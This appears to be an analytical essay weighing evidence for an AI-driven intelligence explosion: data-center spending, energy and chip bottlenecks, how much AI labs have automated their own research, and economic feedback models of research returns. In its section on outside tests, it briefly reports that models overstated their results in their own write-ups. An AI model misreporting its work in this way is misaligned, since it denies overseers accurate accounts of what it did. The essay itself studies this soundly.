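The example assumes that the sector's prices hold steady. If its output grows by 50 percent a year but its prices fall by a third each year, customers keep spending the same amount and its share stays at 1 percent. Its contribution to growth then stays at half a percentage point a year.

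AI computing does reasonably well on this test. It is a small sector growing fast, and spending on it is rising faster than its prices are falling, so its share is growing. But the figure of almost 1 percent measures companies' spending on chips and buildings rather than sales of AI. Anthropic, one of the two leading AI developers, had annualized revenue of $9 billion at the start of 2026, $30 billion three months later, and reportedly almost $45 billion by May, which is about 0.04 percent of world output. Measured by sales, the whole AI sector is probably well below 1 percent.

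AI capital spending is also growing too slowly to match Hanson's forecast. It doubles about every 16 months, whereas his model predicts a growth mode in which the economy doubles within weeks. If AI computing is the start of a new mode, the transition will be slower than he forecast. Looking for a sector that already doubles every 2.3 weeks would not help much, because such a sector could start at a billionth of world output, about $100,000 a year, and overtake everything else 30 doublings later, in 69 weeks.

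### Decades of faster computers

One objection is that computing has passed this kind of test before, and no transition followed. In 2000 Hanson noted that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades, and called this "at least suggestive". Yet the world economy grew at its ordinary pace both before 2000 and in the quarter century since. A sector can grow fast for a long time while the whole economy grows at an ordinary rate. *Balanced Growth Revisited* (Whelan, 2000) shows that American output of durable goods, which include computers, has consistently grown faster than the rest of the economy.

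Falling prices explain much of this. Computers did not take over the economy, so their prices must have fallen nearly as fast as their quantity grew. Hanson also urges caution more generally, because processes that grow much faster than the economy "almost always slow down as they become limited by" its size. They very rarely change the economy enough to raise total growth to their own rate.

The usual reply is that faster computers can't lift the limit that the number of workers places on production until machines can do the workers' jobs. A comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes results from his model of machine intelligence. In the model, world product grows by 4.3 percent a year with ordinary computers, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year with machines that can replace people, doubling every 18 months.

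Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to research. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold, with a factor of 10 from models becoming more efficient to run and 2.5 from more hardware. If AI contributed one thousandth as much research as people do, at that growth rate it would contribute 2.5 percent as much after one year, 62 percent after two, and almost 16 times as much after three. Total research effort would look nearly normal for most of that period.

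This conclusion does not depend heavily on growing budgets. If spending stayed flat, the same method would give growth of about 7 times a year (4.5 from efficiency times 1.5 from hardware), and AI would take about three and a half years to match human researchers instead of a little over two. The more questionable assumption is that AI research effort can be counted in units of human researchers. If AI can do most of a researcher's job but not all of it, a million copies may still have to wait for people to do the rest.

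The threshold reply is plausible, but anyone who accepts it should rely less on computing trends, because they show that growth might be very fast after the threshold but not where the threshold is. Hanson's draft cites forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil that computers could substitute for most human labor once a desktop machine matched the raw computing power of a human brain, roughly in the mid-2020s. Those years have come, and people still do most work. Because one can always say that the threshold is a little further away, the reply needs separate evidence about which jobs machines can do.

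Falling chip prices are almost no evidence of a transition, because nearly everyone expected them to keep falling. The rise in spending is stronger evidence, because AI investment could easily have stopped far below 1 percent of world output. But investors might also spend this much on a technology that turned out to be only as useful as railroads. If we guess that the chance of this much spending by now is 80 percent if a transition is near and 30 percent if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2.7. That would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 23 percent. Chip sales, training compute and electricity demand add little further evidence, because the spending causes most of their growth.

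### Limits on further growth

If Hanson's caveat applies to AI computing, limits set by the rest of the economy should be starting to appear, and several are.

Electric power is one constraint on the growth of computing power. AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, but performance per dollar improves at roughly the same rate. A dollar's worth of chips therefore uses about as much power as before, and if spending grows by 70 percent a year, so does the power needed for new chips. Electricity grids can't expand at that pace. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what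 the local grids can support, and the agency expects that some will never be built. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the data centers they would supply.

The IEA's investment figure suggests that the boom will level off. An extra $4 trillion by 2030 is at most about $1 trillion a year, roughly what Epoch AI thinks companies are already spending on AI in 2026. The two figures differ somewhat in coverage, since the IEA also counts grids, power plants and data centers that do other work. Still, its forecast fits a sector that stays near 1 percent of world output much better than one growing toward 10 percent. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, bottlenecks make the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term, but investment in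 energy equipment and chip factories could relieve them and allow faster growth later.

Chips are scarce too. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint in 2026 because new factories take years to build. One bottleneck is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into a single unit. The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all of this packaging for AI chips. But Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity more than doubled each year on average, so this bottleneck has slowed the boom but not stopped it.

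High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. By the spring of 2026, its three manufacturers had already sold most of that year's supply. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by about 30 percent in a few months because customers couldn't get newer chips. Old chips normally get cheaper. Epoch AI's price series would not show such a rise, because it ends in 2025 and uses purchase prices, not rents. Falling prices allow computing power to grow without taking a larger share of the economy, but they can stall when demand exceeds what the factories can produce.

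Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year of lead time. If the trend simply continued, a single AI company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Epoch AI compared the capital spending of five large technology companies with the cash their businesses generate. Spending was growing by 70 percent a year and cash flow by 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This seems to have happened about on time. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in that quarter. A year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion.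 Microsoft still had a surplus, but it was far too small to cover the other three companies' shortfall.

This need not end the boom. The companies still report profits, since accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use. They can also borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. But lenders will want to see enough sales to repay the debt.

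AI developers face the same problem sooner because their computing grows faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, or over 2 percent of world output. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's operating AI chips. They had perhaps 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. At recent growth rates, they would have about 80 percent within five years and could then grow only as fast as the total supply.

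For their computing to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. If it hasn't, the growth of computing will slow, but AI could still progress. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, each generation would be better than the last, and researchers could keep improving the algorithms.

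## How much of AI research has AI taken over?

Researchers who improve AI algorithms now delegate much of their daily work to AI. Good's argument depends on AI doing this work, and no other present sign is as specific to an intelligence explosion.

People who agree on that still disagree about how much today's use of AI in research means. Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Some observers took AI's role in research as evidence that full automation was on its way, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Part of the trouble is that people mix up four measures:

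- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research work that AI completes with little supervision
- how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it
- how much faster AI improves as a result

A high number for one of these measures doesn't imply a high number for the others. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its working software in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a post that misreported this as 80 percent of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents". An agent is an AI program that works through a task in many steps, such as by writing code, running it and fixing the errors.

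### The share of code

Code is the easiest of the four to count, and AI's share of it has risen fast. At Google, AI generated 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers review all of it. At Anthropic, AI's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

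The eightfold increase in code overstates the increase in research, partly because some of the code serves purposes that nobody would have paid a person to work on. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would otherwise have gone undone, including interactive charts and speculative exploration. This work has some value, but presumably less than the work people were already willing to do by hand.

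The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in the wider software industry. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Faster coding does not speed up the other work needed before a program reaches users, which includes deciding whether it is worth releasing, checking that it works and fitting it together with everything else.

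### Work that people hand over

Research that a person can hand to an AI system and get back finished is a better sign of automation. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, cites Anthropic's figures for its internal AI research and development. AI systems completed 26 percent of that work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. "High-level supervision" presumably means that a person sets the goal and judges the result but doesn't steer the steps in between.

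The starting figure of 1 percent is odd, because in Anthropic's earlier staff survey most employees already thought they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 percent of their work. Either the staff overestimated how much they could delegate, or the newer figure comes from a much stricter count.

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, delegated 11.9 percent of their pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) entirely to an AI agent in September 2026, up from 7.5 percent in April. The other 88 percent in September still needed human work, even though AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. These are DeepMind's figures, as summarized by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

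These two series cover almost the same five months, but extrapolating them gives very different forecasts. Shares like these often follow an S-curve, on which the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) grow by a constant factor per unit of time. Anthropic's odds grew 35-fold in five months, and DeepMind's grew 1.7-fold. If both trends continued, Anthropic's share would pass 50 percent about six weeks after August, and DeepMind's in about 20 months. The two laboratories have broadly similar technology, so most of this difference probably comes from what they count. Neither series is a sound basis for extrapolation until both laboratories count the same thing.

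OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long its agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, states that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor as of mid-August. OpenAI counts every eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday, including time run by agents that other agents launched. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. An agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem, so the figure shows how heavily researchers use agents but is weak evidence of how much the agents accomplish.

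In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as an AI that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks. Agents do more of every kind of research activity than they did in January, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of their output.

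OpenAI's success rates are more informative than its running times. In a second report with the same main title, published in November, OpenAI estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs, 58 percent when doing analysis, 43 percent when building research infrastructure, 35 percent when launching training runs, and 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié*.

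OpenAI's September report should be read with some caution because it used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they hand over only what they expect agents to manage, the success rate overstates how much of all research agents could do, but the trend understates progress if the tasks get harder as agents improve. Even so, the share of half-day to full-day tasks that agents finish alone has nearly tripled in seven months, which is among the strongest evidence that AI is taking over research work as well as typing.

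### How much more researchers get done

Researchers report large gains from using AI. In an Anthropic survey described by Business Standard, 130 employees estimated how much more they produced with AI than they would without it, and the typical answer was about four times as much. Anthropic warned that such figures probably overstate the true gain. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, obtained self-reports of about a twofold gain in its own work and also recommends great caution.

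The caution is warranted because developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because most later figures are estimates by the people using the tools. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers were unwilling to take on tasks they might have to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least. The results suggested a modest speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable.

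OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The multiplier is smaller if the team's output also depends on computing power, because losing 40 percent of the people then reduces output by less than 40 percent.

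Anthropic's overall judgment fits this range. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes this alongside the statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of the company's code.

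A doubling of research speed is compatible with the figure of 26 percent. Suppose AI completes 26 percent of the work without taking any human time, and people do the other 74 percent at their old speed. Research then goes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do their remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible with good tools, but it is a large gain for the tasks that are hardest to hand over to AI.

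### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have studied what agents can contribute to AI research on their own. METR's July 2026 study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Contestants have already made most of the easy improvements to the training code. The contest has also produced at least one method that is now common well outside it, the Muon optimizer.

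METR compared people and agents by cost. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1 percent faster, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave agents the code as it stood in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds, and tracked their progress as they spent money on computing. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than humans for the same money only when the budget is below this horizon.

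After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2 percent, or one second of training time. The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but all of their gains came from random variation in running time and disappeared when METR ran the models' final code again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR judged about 70 percent of their changes good enough for the contest.

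A company can't simply run a good agent many times and add up the gains. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a second agent of the same kind finds them gone, while a person can still reach the higher branches. In earlier tests, too, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The test probably understates how much AI helps research in practice, because the agents worked alone. A researcher who picks the promising ideas and lets agents try them out might do much better than either could separately. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, though it doubts a cheaper setup would have led to a much larger speed-up. But the companies may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are.

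Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested more original research. It gave models the problem that a recent training method had solved, without showing them the method, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior knowledge of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent such methods.

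Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. Agents did all the engineering on both. The original researchers then reviewed the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, but this matches OpenAI's account of its own work, in which agents build and monitor things well and people still decide what is worth doing.

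An Anthropic experiment seems to show the opposite. It gave agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the strong model's potential that the weak supervisor brought out. Agents scored 97 percent and two human researchers scored 23 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while the two people had about a week.

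The main difference is probably that Anthropic's agents could try an idea, see its score and try again, hundreds of times if necessary. The study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such score, so the researchers reviewing the papers had to judge whether the work answered the question. NanoGPT does have a score, but people had already put much effort into it, while few had worked on Anthropic's problem. Agents therefore do best on problems that have a clear measure of success and that few people have worked on. How much of AI research consists of such problems is unknown, and laboratories have good reason to turn more of it into them.

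AI's judgment may be improving as well. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This is a real gain, but agreeing with a researcher about the next step is easier than choosing a good project.

### The pace of progress

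Even if researchers get more done, AI need not improve at the same rate. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, found a way to make one of the small programs that multiply matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1 percent, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, so the program must have accounted for only about a twentieth of that time.

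Suppose coding used to take 40 percent of researchers' time at a laboratory, and agents make it eight times as fast. Coding now takes 5 percent of the old working time and everything else still takes 60 percent, so the same work takes 65 percent as long and the researchers are about 1.54 times as productive. Suppose also that progress depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling both doubles the rate of progress but doubling only one multiplies it by the square root of 2. If computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.54, or about 1.24.

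The inputs are invented, but they show how an accurately reported eightfold gain in coding can become a 24 percent gain in progress. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its own figures, because the least automatable tasks will take up more and more of researchers' time and computing power also limits what they can try. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

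In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no significant speedup across the whole process from idea to finished model. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

The evidence behind the finding was a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterward. The later rate was 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The data therefore can't rule out a speed-up of the size in the example above. METR's trial suggests that a dozen people's impressions can't settle whether there was one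 either.

Google's leaders gave a different account in public. The same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further, telling the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (interview summarized in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

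The report and the interview could both be right. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, and something may have changed between September and November. Self-improvement could also be real but too small to detect. But as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out, Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the effect, so his remark is weak evidence against a finding that was at least based on a measurement. Records of model performance could also show a change of pace, but only after some time.

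### How far to trust the laboratories

Most of these numbers come from companies that benefit when people believe progress is fast. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *the work now within reach*, an essay about how more capable models give customers more to spend money on. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a startup called Recursive Superintelligence. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the research intern goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself.

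Selective reporting is a bigger worry than false numbers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined what Google left out when it described how its agents had built a simple operating system. Google did not clearly state how many attempts the agents had needed or whether people had stepped in during the final run. It also did not check whether the agents had copied code from the many student operating systems online. Without these details, readers can't tell whether agents can do this reliably or did it once.

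Laboratories also have reasons not to report a large speed-up in their safety documents, since doing so gives regulators a reason to intervene and may require the laboratory to adopt costly safeguards. DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration contradicted what Brin was saying that week, but it also supported the company's conclusion that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was low for now. The finding was therefore not simply an admission against the company's interest.

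A company's claim that AI has sped up its research is weaker evidence if the company would probably have made the claim anyway. Suppose a laboratory where AI has doubled the pace of research has a 95 percent chance of announcing a speed-up, and one where little has changed has a 70 percent chance, because the news attracts customers and investors. By Bayes' rule, an announcement then raises the odds of a doubling, relative to little change, by a factor of only about 1.4. The factors for several companies can't simply be multiplied together, because the companies share the same motive and watch each other. A figure deserves more weight if the company defines it and keeps reporting it on the same terms whether it rises or falls. OpenAI's success rates come closest to this so far.

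The outside tests don't have the commercial problem, but they lag behind the newest models. The best models in METR's July results were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger ones. Outsiders also can't see the laboratories' unreleased models or private research problems.

A forecaster could weigh the two kinds of evidence by guessing how likely each would be if an intelligence explosion is near and if it is not. Suppose the chance that agents would do this much research work alone by late 2026 is 80 percent if an explosion is near and 25 percent if it is not, a ratio of 3.2. Suppose the chance that they would still fall well short in tests of original research is 60 percent if an explosion is near and 90 percent if it is not, a ratio of two thirds. If the two are conditionally independent, their joint ratio is about 2.1, which raises a 20 percent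 probability of an intelligence explosion to about 35 percent. Someone who thinks good engineering agents were likely in any case would use a smaller ratio for the first. By the same reasoning, a model that invented a training method as good as the one in Epoch AI's test, without having seen it, would be much stronger evidence than another rise in the share of code.

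## Could AI research by AI keep accelerating?

If AI took over all the research that improves AI, progress would probably speed up at once, because a laboratory could run far more AI researchers than it employs people. It is less clear that progress would keep speeding up. Better AI would do better research, but researchers in any field tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects, and much of the debate is about which numbers to use in it.

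### The feedback model

The model has two main quantities. A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing. E is research effort, counted in researchers. The version that GovAI uses amounts to:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves its growth rate unless research effort grows too.

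As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Under full automation, the researchers are copies of the AI itself. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. Here r is the return to research, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

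GovAI's central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Research effort must then grow by 65 percent for each doubling of A to keep the growth rate steady. Automation makes research effort grow by 100 percent, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. GovAI starts from an estimate that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and finds that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

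If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, so that β is 1.75 and r is 0.8, research effort would have to grow by 138 percent for each doubling to keep the pace steady. Automation still increases effort by only 100 percent, so progress slows. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, with λ at 1.40 throughout.

| Doubling of A | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
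| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 31 |
| All nine together | 17 | 41 | 129 |

With r at 1.39, A reaches infinity after about 19 months. That can't happen, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

The value of r determines whether a speedup lasts, but even a loop with r below 1 could produce a burst of fast progress. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands of people to do AI research. Suppose full automation initially makes progress ten times as fast, and r is 0.8. The first doubling then takes two weeks, and nine doublings take about 13 months, by which point progress has slowed almost to today's pace. That is still faster than the 17 months in GovAI's accelerating case, which starts from today's pace.

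GovAI's estimate of 17 months also depends on a high value of λ. It uses 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models of this kind assume that λ is at most 1. With r still at 1.39, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if λ were 0.5. Early evidence on AI agents suggests that λ is low. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), finds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but the gains often shrink very quickly on harder problems.

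### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did nearly all of it. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how fast efficiency has improved in several fields. Training an image recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, they used Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months. The cost of running these models halved every 3.6 months, but some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling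 time of about six months for language models and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied three fields separately, and GovAI averaged their results to get its values of λ and β. Their central estimate of r is 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses people in neighboring fields whose ideas also helped.

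Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arrives at a lower figure. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year in this estimate and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency figure pools four measures that disagree widely. Dividing each of them by the same growth in staff shows how much depends on the choice:

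| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that work better the more computing a developer uses, and a factor of only 2.6 came from everything else. The feedback model holds computing power fixed, so if most software gains depend on ever larger training runs, those gains would run out. But 0.10 is probably too pessimistic, since laboratories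 already have enormous computers and may not have found all the methods that work well at their present scale.

Such uncertain estimates shouldn't change anyone's mind much. If the interval around Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 describes the likely error, that estimate would be only about 1.1 times as probable if the true r were 1.3 as if it were 0.8. For Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate, the ratio is about 15, but only if their interval covers every source of error. They don't think it does, because their measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which puts r at 1.2, objected that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and that the formal presentation could make such numbers look better founded than they are.

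### Computing power for experiments

A fully automated laboratory would have plenty of researchers but no more computers. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so a shortage of computing power could slow even an enormous workforce.

How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labor can replace computing power, for example by planning experiments more carefully. Suppose labor and computing matter equally at first, and labor then grows a thousandfold while computing stays the same. Research output rises about 270-fold if the elasticity is 2, 32-fold if it is 1, and slightly less than twofold if it is 0.5.

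The value of r that the loop needs also depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the threshold is still r = 1 in the long run. If it is exactly 1, with equal weights, each doubling of software quality has only half its usual effect on research effort, so r must be above 2. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, the loop eventually fades no matter how high r is.

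Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI laboratories to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

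Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. That helps if small experiments stay useful. But better algorithms make the largest training runs more powerful too, and if an experiment must always be, say, a hundredth of the size of those runs, the laboratory can do no more experiments than before.

Whether AI research can keep accelerating depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and an automated workforce might do this better. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance much more at large scale than at small scale, so a small test would have missed most of its value. Nobody has published enough data from inside the laboratories to settle the question.

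Training data could become scarce too. According to GovAI, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can try a problem many times and learn from automatic checks. AI research often offers similarly fast feedback, but in a field such as biology, developers may have to wait for slower results from the physical world.

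### Tasks that resist automation

GovAI's calculation starts from the point when AI can do all the research. It also assumes that making AI smarter helps research as much as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which GovAI calls potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats researchers' quality as interchangeable with their number. If the model were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

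Tadepalli's model instead separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People always keep some of the work, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, cheap AI labor becomes plentiful, but the tasks left to people hold back progress, a bottleneck that economists associate with Baumol. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers must cover more and more tasks.

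The remaining human work limits research less if tasks can partly replace each other. Suppose AI does 90 percent of research tasks at no cost and people do the other 10 percent. If no task can replace another, research output can rise tenfold at most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, as Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold.

Tadepalli estimates how fast this ceiling rises from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of that growth came from better software. Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The estimated returns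 on capability are then 3.45, far above the 1 that the loop needs, although the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

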